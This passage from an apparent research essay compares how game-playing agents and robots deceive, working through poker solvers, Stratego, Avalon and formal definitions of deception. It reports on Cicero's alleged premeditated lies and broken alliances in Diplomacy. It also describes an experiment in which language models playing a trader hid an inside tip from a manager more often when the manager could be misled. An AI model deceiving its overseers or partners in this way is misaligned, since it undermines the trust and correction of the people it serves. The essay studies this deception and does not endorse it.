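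The same intervention could test for a partner model in a deceiver. Researchers could train a robot to hide from seekers with different sensors, find where its network represents the seeker's type, and change that representation from vision to infrared. If the robot then left a false heat signature instead of muddy tracks, it would be using a partner model that nobody had built. Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent is a poor candidate for this test because its teammates all used the same fixed policy during its training, so it had no need to tell different kinds of target apart. Mon-Williams and colleagues' results suggest that deceivers trained against many different targets would be better candidates, since every deceiver already has some influence over what its target does.

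## Equilibrium solvers: bluffing without a model of the individual

A program can also bluff without having observed its opponent. The solver CFR+, which won chips from GPT-4's Suspicion-Agent, learned poker by playing both sides of the game, and its bluffs follow from the rules and payoffs alone. Poker with only three cards is simple enough that such bluffs can be calculated by hand, and the calculation also shows how much knowing a particular opponent would be worth.

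### Learning from regret

Most poker solvers use a method based on regret, the amount by which another action would have done better than the one the player chose. Neller and Lanctot (2013) explain it with rock-paper-scissors in *An Introduction to Counterfactual Regret Minimization*. A player chooses rock and loses a dollar to paper. Paper would have earned 0 and scissors 1, so the player's regret is 0 for rock, 1 for paper and 2 for scissors. Under a rule called regret matching, the player chooses each action with probability proportional to its accumulated positive regret, so the next choice is paper with probability 1/3 and scissors with probability 2/3. If the player chooses scissors and loses to rock, the totals become 1, 3 and 2, and the probabilities become 1/6, 1/2 and 1/3.

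An opponent that knew this rule could predict the player's bias and exploit it. Solvers therefore apply regret matching to both sides in simulated games. In a two-player zero-sum game, the average of each side's strategies over these games approaches a Nash equilibrium. In rock-paper-scissors, this means choosing each action a third of the time.

Zinkevich, Johanson and colleagues (2007), in *Regret Minimization in Games with Incomplete Information*, extended the idea to games with several moves and hidden information. Their method, counterfactual regret minimisation or CFR, works on information sets. An information set is everything a player knows when it has to decide, such as its own card and the bets so far. The solver repeats these steps many times:

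1. At every information set, it uses regret matching to set the probability of each action. At the start, all actions are equally likely.
2. It calculates what each action would earn on average if both sides then followed their current strategies.
3. It subtracts what the current strategy earns at that point, multiplies the difference by the probability that the deal and the other player's actions lead there, and adds the result to the action's accumulated regret.
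4. It adds the current strategy to a running average.

The probability in step 3 leaves out the player's earlier choices. The solver evaluates each decision as if the player had aimed to reach that point in the game, which is why the regret is called "counterfactual". Neller and Lanctot stress that the average strategy approaches equilibrium, while the latest strategy may keep changing.

### The first few passes in Kuhn poker

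Kuhn poker uses a jack, a queen and a king. Two players each put one chip in the pot and receive one card. The first player can check or bet one more chip. If the first player bets, the second must call or fold. If the first player checks, the second can check or bet, and the first must call or fold in response to a bet. The higher card wins unless somebody folds. A player therefore wins or loses 2 chips if someone calls a bet, and 1 otherwise.

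In the first pass, both players choose each action half the time. With a jack, the first player loses 0.5 chips on average by betting and 1.25 by checking, partly because it still calls half of the bets that follow a check. Betting loses less, so in the second pass the first player always bets its jacks. By then, the second player has learned to call with a queen or a king, so betting a jack loses 2 chips and checking would lose only 1. In the third pass, the first player bets its jacks 37.5 per cent of the time.

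A bet with a jack can win only if the opponent folds, so it is a bluff. A bet with a king is a value bet, which earns more if the opponent calls. The solver only accumulates regrets, without representing either concept.

### Why there is one bluff for every three value bets

Suppose the second player has a queen and the first player bets. The first player must have a jack or a king. Folding loses 1 chip, while calling wins 2 against a jack and loses 2 against a king. If *q* is the probability of a jack, calling earns on average

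2*q* − 2(1 − *q*) = 4*q* − 2

This equals −1, the result of folding, when *q* is 1/4. If fewer than a quarter of the bets are bluffs, the second player should always fold the queen, which would make extra bluffs profitable. If more than a quarter are bluffs, the second player should always call with the queen, which would make bluffing unprofitable. With one bluff for every three value bets, the second player can't gain by switching between calling and folding.

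Because jacks and kings are equally common, the first player gets this ratio by betting a king three times as often as a jack. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) notes that the probability of bluffing with a jack, *α*, can be anywhere from 0 to 1/3 in equilibrium. The first player then bets a king with probability 3*α*. The second player always calls with a king, never calls with a jack and calls with a queen a third of the time. If the first player checks, the second bets all its kings and a third of its jacks, which is again one bluff for every three value bets. The first player loses 1/18 of a chip per hand on average.

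*Human strategic decision making in parametrized games* (2021) gives the same equilibria and observes that they contain elements of deceptive behaviour. A bet with a jack moves the opponent's estimate away from the truth. An opponent holding a queen considers a jack and a king equally likely before the bet, but afterwards gives the jack a probability of only 1/4.

### What knowing the opponent would add

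A partner model could estimate how often this particular opponent calls with a queen. Let that probability be *c*. With a jack, the first player loses 1 chip by checking, provided it folds to any later bet. If it bets, half of its opponents have a king and call, and the other half have a queen. Its average result is

½ × (−2) + ½ × [(1 − *c*) × 1 + *c* × (−2)] = −½ − 3*c*/2

This is better than −1 if *c* is below 1/3. The table shows the results of bluffing with every jack and checking with every queen and king, assuming the opponent otherwise plays its equilibrium strategy.

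| How often the opponent calls with a queen | Result of checking a jack | Result of betting a jack | Change per hand compared with equilibrium play |
|---|---|---|---|
| Never | −1 | −0.5 | +1/6 |
| One time in three | −1 | −1 | 0 |
| Always | −1 | −2 | −1/3 |

Against an opponent that never calls with a queen, the bluff gains half a chip per jack, or a sixth of a chip per hand. If the opponent notices and starts calling every time, the bluffer loses twice what it had been gaining.

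An opponent that always folds its queens can't exploit the equilibrium strategy, but the strategy gains nothing from this mistake. Its bluffs succeed more often, while its bets with a king no longer win an extra chip from a queen. The strategy makes one bluff for every three value bets, and at that ratio the two effects cancel out.

Other mistakes do cost the opponent chips. If it calls with a jack, which can't win, it loses an extra chip whenever the first player has bet a king. A first player with *α* = 1/3 bets every king and gains a sixth of a chip per hand from this. One with *α* = 0 never bets and gains nothing, although both strategies are part of an equilibrium. *On self-play computation of equilibrium in poker* (2018) found that in a related game, basic CFR reaches one of the many equilibria more or less at random, and generally not the one that best exploits errors.

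### Beliefs about cards, not about the player

A solver does model which cards its opponent may hold. When it has the queen and faces a bet, it starts with equal probabilities for the jack and the king, multiplies them by the equilibrium betting rates *α* and 3*α*, and finds that the jack has a probability of *α*/(*α* + 3*α*) = 1/4. It still uses 1/4 even if this opponent has not bluffed once in a thousand hands. Murgoci, Spaan and Oren (2026) point out in *AlphaExploitem* that leading equilibrium agents treat every hand as a separate encounter and discard the rest of the session.

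The assumed betting rates still count as a model of another agent in Albrecht and Stone's broad sense, because they predict actions from the history of the hand. But the solver uses the same rates for every opponent. The rate at which a player in equilibrium would bet a jack is enough for it to choose its own bluffs. Wagner and Arkin's hider, by contrast, changed its false signal after learning which sensors a seeker had.

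### From poker to Avalon

Full-sized poker has too many situations for a solver to visit all of them in every pass. Cepheus, a program for two-player limit Texas hold'em, needed 68 days on 4,800 processors with the faster CFR+ variant. According to *Stochastic Regret Minimization in Extensive-Form Games*, the poker programs Libratus and Pluribus used Monte Carlo versions of CFR, which sample parts of the game. This gave each program a blueprint, or rough strategy for the whole game. During play, they calculated a more detailed strategy for the current situation.

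Libratus beat champion players at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus followed in 2019 in games with more than two players. According to *AI Finds A Way* (2026), Libratus used aggressive "overbets", unusually large bets that were not part of top-level play at the time. A program trained only to copy experts would probably not have made these bets, and Libratus could benefit from them without knowing anything about the individual champions.

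DeepRole combined CFR with logical deduction about roles to play the hidden-role game Avalon. With two spies among five players, for example, there are ten possible pairs of spies. If a two-player mission fails, at least one of its members must be a spy, which rules out the three pairs drawn from the other players. DeepRole weighted the remaining possibilities by how likely its strategy would make the observed actions for players with those roles. *Finding Friend and Foe in Multi-Agent Games* (2019) reports that it surpassed both human players and earlier programs. It did not talk to the other players, so it could hide a spy only through votes and missions. Its designers left communication for future work.

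### Stratego and Generals.io

In Stratego, each player secretly arranges 40 pieces, then tries to capture the other's flag. A piece's type stays hidden until it fights. There are over 10³³ possible arrangements, compared with 1,326 private hands in Texas hold'em, so methods designed for poker require too much computation.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, introduced Ataraxos, the first Stratego program to outperform the best human players. It was trained by reinforcement learning on 163 million games against itself. In games with hidden information, self-play can cycle, with each strategy replaced by one that beats it. The researchers prevented this by penalising strategies that became too predictable and limiting the size of each update. They relaxed the penalty and shrank the updates as training went on.

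Ataraxos also has a belief network, which predicts the types of the opponent's hidden pieces. Before each move, Ataraxos uses the network to generate possible arrangements of those pieces, plays its candidate moves forward from each one and favours the moves that turn out well. But the network learned only from games that Ataraxos played against itself, so in effect it predicts which pieces Ataraxos would have if it had made the opponent's moves. The researchers trained the network with dropout, which randomly disables parts of it, to help it cope with people who play differently.

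Pim Niemeijer, a four-time Stratego world champion, played Ataraxos 20 times over three weeks. The researchers told him that the program would not adapt to his play, so he could look for a weakness and keep using it. He won one game, drew four and lost 15. Ataraxos then won 38 of 40 demonstration games at the 2025 World Championship. A related program won all four of its series against top players of Barrage Stratego, a smaller variant that requires more risk-taking and bluffing.

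These results are strong evidence that bluffing well against people doesn't require a model of the individual, but weaker evidence that nobody could exploit Ataraxos. A best response to it is far too large to compute exactly, and a program trained only to beat it might find weaknesses that Niemeijer missed in 20 games.

Straka, Lisý and Schmid (2026), in *Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning*, had similar success in a real-time strategy game with hidden information. Their agent trained against itself for seven days on four graphics processors, with a reward based only on whether it won or lost. It beat the two strongest human players 189–67 and 32–18. Plain self-play is not generally guaranteed to approach an equilibrium, so these scores measure the agent's strength against people, not how exploitable it is.

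### Solving the three-corridor game

Wagner and Arkin's hider relied on the seeker believing the signs it detected. The robot's equilibrium strategy is to hide at random with equal odds, which lets it escape two thirds of the time against any seeker, whatever that seeker believes.

Now suppose the robot can also leave tracks. The table shows how often it escapes from three types of seeker. In every row, the robot chooses its hiding place at random.

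| Robot's use of tracks | Seeker trusts tracks | Seeker ignores tracks | Seeker rules out the marked corridor |
|---|---|---|---|
| No tracks | 67% | 67% | 67% |
| Always marks a corridor where it isn't hiding | 100% | 67% | 50% |
| Marks a random corridor, sometimes its own | 67% | 67% | 67% |

False tracks always fool a trusting seeker. A seeker that rules out the marked corridor has only two left to search and finds the robot half the time. If a share *t* of seekers are trusting and the others all rule out the marked corridor, the robot escapes with probability

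*t* + (1 − *t*)/2 = (1 + *t*)/2

This is at least 2/3 if *t* is at least 1/3. A robot that always leaves false tracks therefore needs at least a third of its seekers to be trusting. Otherwise, hiding at random would work at least as well. To choose between the two strategies, the robot needs some information about the seekers it will meet.

The hider's success rate of 78 to 95 per cent in simulation therefore depended on seekers trusting the signs they saw. Against seekers that discount obvious signs, the same policy could do worse than random hiding.

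In equilibrium, the tracks give no information about where the robot is, and the seeker ignores them. If the tracks made the robot more than one-third likely to be in any corridor, the seeker could search there and find the robot more than a third of the time, so the robot would do better to hide at random without leaving tracks. If the seeker searched the marked corridor more than a third of the time, it would search at least one of the others less than a third of the time, and the robot could hide there. If it searched the marked corridor less than a third of the time, the robot could hide there instead.

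The robot can still leave tracks in equilibrium, as long as they reveal nothing. If it marks a random corridor, its tracks are false two thirds of the time and true one third of the time, so each corridor remains equally likely. Dragan and colleagues' disc had two goals, so it lied half the time for the same reason. The sceptical seller in the fruit shop also learned nothing from the buyer's choice, because the buyer would make the same choice whatever its preferences.

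Bluffs work in poker's equilibrium because a bet changes the stakes. The opponent has to risk a chip to find out whether it is a bluff, and a player with a king has more to gain from a call. In the corridor game, the robot can leave tracks anywhere without changing what either side wins. An equilibrium solver would therefore have no reason to leave false tracks, the robot's main means of deception, though a partner model can make them valuable against a trusting seeker.

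### Exploiting a model without relying on it

Johanson, Zinkevich and Bowling (2007), in *Computing Robust Counter-Strategies*, measured how a poker strategy designed to beat one opponent performs against others. They typically observed each of seven programs for 5 million hands, counted its actions in each situation and computed a best response to the resulting model. They then played each response against all seven programs and CFR5, an approximate equilibrium player. The table gives winnings in thousandths of a small bet per hand. A player that always folds loses 750.

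| Strategy | Against its target | Average against all eight opponents | Worst result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best response to A60 | +2,170 | −142 | −701 |
| Best response to A80 | +1,048 | −148 | −557 |
| Best response to PsOpti6 | +330 | −14 | −97 |
| CFR5 | no target | +56 | 0, against itself |

CFR5 won only 93 from A60, a very weak program. But the strategy that won 2,170 from A60 lost to every other opponent.

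Johanson and colleagues' solution was the restricted Nash response. It assumes that the opponent follows the model with probability *p* and is otherwise free to play as well as it can. *Adapting Beyond the Depth Limit* (2025) describes this as adding a random draw to the start of the game. The draw decides whether the opponent must follow the model, and only the opponent sees the result. Solving the modified game gives the response, which is an equilibrium strategy at *p* = 0 and a best response to the model at *p* = 1.

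In Kuhn poker, suppose the model predicts that the opponent never calls with a queen. At *p* = 0.5, the opponent can still call often enough in the free half of its play to bring its overall calling rate up to a third. Extra bluffs would then gain nothing, so the response remains an equilibrium strategy. Once *p* exceeds 2/3, the overall rate can't reach a third (at *p* = 0.8, its maximum is 20 per cent), and the response is to bluff with every jack.

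Larger games have many decisions, so the change is more gradual. Johanson and colleagues found that giving up a small part of the gain against the modelled opponent could greatly reduce a strategy's exploitability, the amount it can lose relative to equilibrium play. They also proved that each restricted response earns as much against the model as any strategy with the same limit on exploitability. The proof doesn't ensure that the model is accurate, however, and *A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (2017) notes that the method needs many observations and can overfit the opponent model. A later version, the data biased response, sets *p* separately for each decision point.

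### Setting a limit on the risk

Safe opponent exploitation limits how much a program may risk when it departs from equilibrium play. In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) credit Ganzfried and Sandholm (2015) with studying strategies that balance exploitation against an explicit safety allowance, based on a model of the opponent and the match history. Li and Huang's own method checks each strategy before the program plays it.

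The program counts the opponent's actions and compares their frequencies with those of equilibrium play. It treats a difference as a habit only when a confidence interval clearly separates the two. It then builds a cautious model of these habits and computes restricted responses with different values of *p*. For each response, it calculates how much a perfect opponent could win, and plays the response only if this amount is below a set limit. A mistake in the model may therefore reduce the program's winnings, but it can't raise the expected loss above the limit, apart from a small numerical error.

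Li and Huang tested this in 800-hand matches of Leduc Hold'em against 24 scripted opponents. The table shows the average gain over equilibrium play, in chips per hand, near the end of a match.

| Strategy | Gain | Highest exploitability |
|---|---|---|
| Equilibrium | 0 | about 0 |
| Best response with perfect knowledge of the opponent | 1.169 | 6.11 |
| Best response to the learned model half the time, equilibrium otherwise | 0.227 | 2.04 |
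| Restricted response, *p* always 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.143 |
| Restricted response, *p* adjusted to stay within a limit of 0.15 | 0.209 | 0.150 |

A restricted response with *p* = 0.5 is much safer than tossing a coin between equilibrium play and a best response, for a similar gain. The coin toss still selects the full best response half the time, while the restricted response allows for a free opponent at every decision. In a separate calculation with a perfect model of one strong deviator, *p* = 0.5 captured 46 per cent of the best response's gain with 6 per cent of its exploitability.

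The adjustable version earned only slightly more than a constant *p* of 0.5, so most of its gain came from the restricted response itself. The adjustable version has the advantage of enforcing the limit, which the constant version stayed below without any check. Against an opponent that computed a new best response every hand, the same system lost 1.79 chips per hand without a limit and less than a hundredth of that with one.

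Because of this safety, the program often makes no attempt to exploit its opponent. It exploited 13 of the 24 opponents and captured about 18 per cent of the gain available with perfect knowledge. Small deviations spread over many decisions are hard to detect. Of the 12 opponents with such habits, the program exploited one after 800 hands and seven after 5,000. Calculating the exact limit also requires going through the entire game, which is possible in Leduc, with its 288 information sets, but not in full poker. For very large games, *Continual Depth-limited Responses for Computing Counter-strategies in Sequential Games* (2021) presents an approximate form of restricted response that looks only a limited number of moves ahead.

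### Learning to use the history of a match

Murgoci and colleagues' AlphaExploitem gives a neural network the record of every earlier hand against the current opponent. The network trained against past versions of itself and a set of weak players with fixed habits. In Leduc Hold'em, it won about 1.0 big blinds per hand (a big blind is a standard unit of betting) from the weak players, compared with about 0.5 for a similar network without the history. When the researchers hid the history from the trained agent, its winnings fell by roughly half. This is direct evidence that remembering the individual opponent helped, but the researchers did not test whether the network represents what an opponent believes.

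AlphaExploitem also did about as well as before against equilibrium players, but this doesn't show that it is hard to exploit. In Kuhn poker, a player that bluffs with every jack and checks every king loses nothing extra to an equilibrium opponent, as the earlier calculation shows, but an opponent that always calls with a queen would win an extra third of a chip per hand from it. Measuring how exploitable a player is requires an opponent that looks for mistakes, such as the best-responding player in Li and Huang's test.

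### More than two players

In a two-player zero-sum game, an equilibrium strategy guarantees a minimum average result against any opponent. This guarantee doesn't hold with three players. Two players can reduce the third's winnings even if they don't mean to cooperate, and strategies taken from different equilibria may not form an equilibrium when combined. In three-player Kuhn poker, one player can change its strategy to shift winnings from one opponent to the other, while its own winnings stay the same and the game remains in equilibrium.

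Finding an equilibrium is also harder. *Variable Bound Tightening for Nash Equilibrium Computation in Multiplayer Imperfect-Information Games* (2026) still uses three-player Kuhn poker, with a deck of only four cards, as a test problem. Pluribus and DeepRole nevertheless played well against people in games with more than two players. Strategies from self-play can therefore work in practice in these games, but the proof that covers two-player solvers doesn't apply.

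### Cicero

Diplomacy adds negotiation and mixed motives. Seven players compete for supply centres on a map and make private, non-binding agreements before everyone moves at once. A player needs allies to make progress but may later gain by attacking them. If every other player ignored messages, as the seeker ignores tracks, cooperation would be much harder.

Cicero, which Meta introduced in 2022, combines equilibrium-style planning with a partner model. It predicts each player's likely moves from the board and the conversation, then plans its own moves in response. A language model writes messages based on these plans. To encourage honesty, Meta trained the language model on messages from human games in which the senders' words matched their actions. Cicero's designers did not intend it to use its predictions about partners to choose false signals.

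Meta AI reports that Cicero played 40 games against 82 people and averaged more than twice their score. It ranked in the top 10 per cent of participants who had played more than one game. Meta presents Cicero's honesty as a strength. The essay *We need to talk about Cicero* quotes Meta's aim of making Cicero "largely honest and helpful" to its partners. It also reports that a team member, Mike Lewis, implied that Cicero could not deliberately deceive.

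Park and colleagues disagree in *AI Deception*, a 2023 survey with the same main title as Chen and colleagues' later one. They searched the records of Cicero's games and reported lies, broken agreements and "premeditated deception". Live Science's *'Master of deception'* describes Cicero planning false alliances that left the other players open to attack. Park told Courthouse News that his team had found many examples of Cicero systematically deceiving people.

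Part of the disagreement is about timing. Suppose Cicero promises to support France and plans to do so, but then receives a better offer, recalculates and attacks France. The promise was honest when Cicero sent it, so the attack is a betrayal but not proof of a lie. If Cicero was already planning the attack when it made the promise, the design meant to keep it honest failed. Park and colleagues' claim of premeditation is about this more serious case. Comparing each message with Cicero's plan at the time could settle individual cases. Selected examples can show that such deception happened, but not how common it was.

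*More Victories, Less Cooperation* (2024) studied Cicero more systematically by translating messages into a formal representation of their meaning and comparing them with the players' moves. The study covered 24 games and more than 27,000 messages, according to USC Viterbi's *Deception, Persuasion, and AI* (2024). This method can count promises broken by Cicero and by people in the same games. But a move that contradicts a message may reflect a lie or a later change of plan, so the comparison can't establish intent without information about what the player planned when sending the message.

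### Partner models and solvers compared

The table compares the two approaches, using the poker results in thousandths of a small bet and the corridor game as examples.

| | Agents that model the partner | Equilibrium solvers |
|---|---|---|
| Information needed | Observations of the partner, or a designer's knowledge of it | Rules and payoffs, plus a great deal of computation in large games |
| Gain against weak partners | High if the model is right: 2,170 from A60, and 100% escapes from trusting seekers | Lower: 93 from A60, and 67% escapes |
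| Loss against strong partners | Can be large: 620 to CFR5 for the response to A60, and only 50% escapes from seekers that rule out the marked corridor | None on average relative to equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games, if the solution is exact |
| More than two players or mixed motives | Can predict each partner separately, as Cicero does, but with no guarantee | No general guarantee, despite good results in poker and Avalon |

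## Which of these agents deceive, and under which definition

A false trail and a solver's bluff can both give the target a false belief, but some definitions count only one of them as deception. The traditional definition is the hardest to apply to a program because it requires the deceiver to intend to cause a false belief. In *Honesty Is the Best Policy* (2023), Ward, Everitt, Toni and Belardinelli made this requirement testable by inferring an agent's beliefs and intentions from how its behaviour would change in other circumstances. They do this with a causal model of the game, which shows which variables influence which others.

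### A formal intentional definition

Sahbane, Ward and Åslund (2023), in *Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception*, apply this definition to small games. A sender deceives a mark about a proposition if:

1. the sender intentionally causes the mark's decision
2. the mark believes the proposition, and it is false
3. the sender does not believe the proposition.

An agent believes a proposition if it acts as though it had observed that the proposition was true, and would have acted differently had it observed that it was false. It intentionally causes an outcome if it chose its policy to bring about that outcome. The test is whether another policy would be at least as good if the outcome were going to happen anyway.

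In the war game, the sender is strong with probability 0.9 and weak otherwise, and only the sender knows which. It defends or retreats, and the mark sees this and decides whether to attack. The sender gets 2 points if the mark does not attack, and 1 more for defending when strong or retreating when weak. The mark wants to attack only a weak sender. In equilibrium, the sender always defends, and the mark attacks only if the sender retreats.

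| Sender's policy | Points if strong | Points if weak | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always defend | 3 | 2 | 2.9 |
| Honest: defend if strong, retreat if weak | 3 | 1 | 2.8 |
| Honest, if the mark never attacks | 3 | 3 | 3.0 |

If the mark would never attack, the honest policy would be better than always defending, so the sender defends to prevent an attack. The mark holds back from a weak sender as it would from a strong one, though it would attack a sender it knew to be weak, so it falsely believes that the weak sender is strong. The sender does not believe this, so all three conditions hold.

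In *The Reasons that Agents Act*, Ward, MacDermott and colleagues (2024) refine the test by requiring the fixed outcomes to be the smallest set that makes the other policy as good. This excludes side effects from what an agent intends. In their example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money and destroys Alice's car. He intended to get the money but not to destroy the car, since he would still start the fire if the car were going to be destroyed anyway.

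The same rule excludes lucky outcomes. If a spy's false signal never reaches a submarine, but the submarine happens to sail into the minefield anyway, the spy did not intentionally cause this. Wagner and Arkin's success rate includes such cases, because seekers with no sensors often searched the wrong corridor by chance.

The formal definition has two weaknesses. In the war game, both types of sender defend, so seeing a defence leaves the mark's estimate of the probability that the sender is strong at 0.9. The definition counts this as a false belief because the mark acts as it would if it were certain that the sender was strong.

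The first condition also concerns the mark's decision, not its belief. Suppose a robot hides in the left corridor and locks the door, so the seeker searches the centre instead. The robot intended this search, and the seeker acts as though the robot were in the centre. All three conditions can hold even though the lock would work just as well on a seeker that drew no conclusions about where the robot was.

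### Which system has to adapt

A test of intention based only on payoffs would count too many agents as intentional deceivers. Floreano and colleagues' evolved robots, which drew competitors away from food by flashing elsewhere, would pass such a test because a robot would do just as well without flashing if its competitors were certain to stay away. But Sahbane and colleagues' definition applies only to systems that would adapt their policy if their actions had different effects. An evolved robot would presumably go on flashing for the rest of its life even if flashing stopped working, because only evolution over many generations would change the policy.

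A trained network is harder to classify, because its behaviour can respond to what it observes even though its weights are fixed. Ward and colleagues discuss an agent trained on a video game in which a coin was always at the far end of the level. When researchers placed the coin directly in front of the agent, it ignored the coin and ran to the end, so getting the coin was not a sufficient reason for its behaviour. An agent trained with coins in many places changed course.

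Researchers could test Aitchison and colleagues' red player in a similar way, by placing it in games where the blue players already hold a false belief about its role that will not change. If red then stopped acting innocent and went straight for the general, this would be evidence that it had acted innocent to influence their beliefs.

Such tests can mislead. GPT-4 translated French instructions for making an explosive, but refused when the user added that they already knew how to make it. Ward and colleagues point out that a naive reading of the test implies that GPT-4 had intended to teach the user. A simpler explanation is that the extra sentence made the request look more dangerous.

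### Definitions from signalling theory

Signalling theorists leave the sender's intentions out of the definition. In *Toward a Formal Analysis of Deceptive Signaling*, Fallis and Lewis start from the work of the philosopher Brian Skyrms, who wanted a definition that would cover even bacteria. For Skyrms, a signal is misleading if it lowers the probability of the true state or raises the probability of a false one. Such a signal is deceptive if the sender sends it systematically and benefits at the receiver's expense.

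Fallis and Lewis accept the general idea but argue that Skyrms's version covers too much. Their example uses a ball under one of three cups, but it can be adapted to the corridors. Suppose the robot is on the left and the seeker learns that the right corridor is empty. The probability of the centre rises from 1/3 to 1/2, so Skyrms would call this evidence misleading, even though the seeker is now closer to the truth. Fallis and Lewis instead call a signal misleading if it makes the probabilities as a whole less accurate. By this definition, muddy tracks that raise the probability of the centre to 0.8 are misleading when the robot is on the left.

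Fallis and Lewis require that a deceptive signal benefit the sender, not that the sender intend to deceive. This rules out accidents, because selection or learning preserves signals that help the sender. A robot whose tyres happen to fling mud in a misleading direction does not count as deceptive, but it would if training kept the tyres because they misled seekers. Fallis and Lewis also drop the requirement that the receiver lose, since people tell white lies. Their definition can therefore cover Wagner's robot when it announced the wrong colour and both players gained.

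### Two equilibrium players, opposite verdicts

The formal intentional definition and Fallis and Lewis's definition disagree about the war game. The weak sender's defence leaves the mark's probabilities unchanged, so Fallis and Lewis would say that the sender keeps the mark in the dark but does not mislead it.

The disagreement is reversed for a bluff in Kuhn poker. When the first player bets with a jack, an opponent with a queen becomes less accurate about the first player's card. Fallis and Lewis can count this as deception because the bluff is part of an equilibrium, which they consider a very good explanation of why a signal persists. The bet doesn't mislead an opponent with a king. In equilibrium the first player never bets with a queen, so the bet reveals the jack.

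The intentional definition gives a different answer. Against an opponent in equilibrium, a player with a jack does no better by betting than by checking. The smallest set of outcomes that must be held fixed to make checking as good as betting is therefore empty, so it doesn't include the opponent's fold. This means the bluffer did not intend the fold, when compared with a player that checks every jack.

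If the opponent never calls with a queen, the payoffs give a player a reason to bluff to make the opponent fold, but an equilibrium solver would not bluff more often as a result.

### Four tests

Researchers can tell these kinds of agent apart by changing the target or the deceiver and seeing what happens to the false signal. Some of the results below come from experiments, while others are predictions based on an agent's design.

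These agents differ in how they would respond if their target's senses changed. Wagner and Arkin's simulated hider could learn which sensors a seeker had and choose heat, sound or track signals to suit them. The squirrel robot could not adapt. Floreano and colleagues' robots would keep flashing at robots that could not see blue light until evolution changed the flashing robots' behaviour. A solver would need to compute a new strategy if its opponent could no longer see the bets, because that would be a different game.

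One way to test for deception is to make it impossible for the target to form the false belief. Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, did this with two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen 3.6. Each played a trading program that had used an inside tip and then had to tell a manager whether it had received non-public information. In one version of the story, the manager already knew. When the manager did not know, the preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher for Gemma and 13 points higher for Qwen.

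The models' answers therefore depended partly on whether they could mislead the manager, even with no money at stake. But the effect was much larger with positively framed questions (59 points for Gemma and 25 for Qwen) than with negatively framed ones (8 for Gemma and 1 for Qwen).

When Sahbane and colleagues removed the sender's influence on the mark during training, the sender in the war game learned the honest policy. In another game, where the sender could earn points only by influencing the mark, it learned nothing. Alon and colleagues' buyer should also become honest if the seller could not see the buyer's first choice.

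Suspicion-Agent did worse at poker without its partner-modelling prompts, and the Avalon spies trained by D-BOS won less often without learned observer views. These results measure success at the game, not whether the agents caused false beliefs. Aitchison and colleagues measured beliefs and found that blue players were less accurate about roles when red had trained with the bonus.

One way to tell these agents apart is to test them against a target that expects deception. Dragan and colleagues' exaggerated paths lost much of their effect once viewers had seen several of them, and Blumenkamp and Prorok's selfish agent lost its advantage when its teammates could adapt. Wagner and Arkin never tried a suspicious seeker, but based on the earlier calculation, always leaving false tracks should work worse against such a seeker than hiding at random. An equilibrium solver would not need to change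 its bluffs. Only an agent that represents the target's suspicion, such as the level-3 buyer, can adjust its signals to that suspicion before losing.

### Verdicts

In the table, a signal is functionally deceptive if it misleads the mark and persists because it benefits the sender. Under the inference-exploiting definition, which follows Ettinger and Jehiel, the mark must misunderstand how the signal arises, and the sender, its designers or its training must exploit that error. The intentional column uses the formal definition and requires the agent itself to adapt.

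| Agent | Functional | Inference-exploiting | Intentional |
|---|---|---|---|
| Camouflaged grasshopper | Yes | Yes, through natural selection | No |
| Squirrel robot | Yes | Yes, through its designers | No, predicted from its fixed rules |
| Wagner and Arkin's hider, trusting seeker | Yes | Yes | Yes, judging by its payoffs and its choice of signals |
| Level-1 buyer, inferring seller | Yes | Yes | Yes, calculated from its payoffs |
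| Red player trained with the bonus | Probably | Probably | Untested in the finished player |
| Suspicion-Agent when it bluffs | Probably | Probably | Untested |
| Floreano and colleagues' unrelated robots | Yes | Yes, through evolution | No, predicted from their fixed controllers |
| Selfish agent on a team's channel | Yes | Yes, until the team adapts | Untested in the finished agent |
| Poker solver in equilibrium | Yes, for some bluffs | No, if the opponent knows its strategy | No, if checking is just as good |
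| Weak sender in the war game | No, in Fallis and Lewis's version | No | Yes |

### Can knowledge of the mark be tacit?

Wagner and Arkin say that a deceiver needs specific knowledge of its mark, but that this knowledge "need not be explicit". Their best argument is that even camouflage depends on the mark's senses. Colours that hide an object from an animal with colour vision will not hide it from a robot that uses infrared, so the signal must suit the mark, and that match needs an explanation.

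This claim would be impossible to test if every fit between a deceiver and its mark counted as knowledge. But changing the mark's senses shows where the deceiver's information is and how quickly it can change. Natural selection has adapted the grasshopper to the predators its ancestors met, and if it meets one that sees in infrared, it cannot use this fact. Wagner and Arkin's hider can change its signal before the next search. Both know the mark in a loose sense, but only the hider can apply new information about an individual mark.

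### Does deception have to aim at a belief?

The best argument for the signalling theorists' definition is that a false signal can harm the receiver in the same way whether or not the sender has intentions. Their definition also explains why the signal persists. In *Robot Betrayal*, Danaher cites the biologist Robert Trivers, who argues that a definition limited to conscious lies misses the much larger category of unconscious deception.

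However, functional definitions can misclassify signals. In *Deception as Cooperation*, Martínez argues that they count some fully cooperative signalling as deceptive, even though neither side exploits the other. They can also exclude mimicry. Females of one firefly genus copy the mating signal of another, then eat the males that respond. Once males adjust their responses to account for the predators, the signal correctly indicates that either a mate or a predator is nearby, and Fallis and Lewis accepted that it is then no longer deceptive.

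The essay *Maybe Lying Can't Exist* discusses whether a lie is still deceptive once receivers have accounted for how often it occurs. Fallis and Lewis, in *Animal deception and the content of signals*, later proposed a new account of what signals mean, under which mimicry does mislead the receiver. *Propositional content in signalling systems* takes a related approach, defining a signal's content as the information it would carry at the nearest separating equilibrium, where different states produce different signals. The mating signal can then mean "mate" and be false when a predator sends it.

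This solution is hard to apply to the corridors, because tracks reveal nothing there in equilibrium. The game therefore has no separating equilibrium that could give the tracks a meaning.

Other writers reserve "deception" for agents that aim to influence another agent's beliefs, which *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) describes as a standard view in philosophy. *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025) adds that a deceiver must privately represent the truth accurately. Behaviour may not be enough to show that an agent meets these conditions. In the war game, for example, the sender defends regardless of its type.

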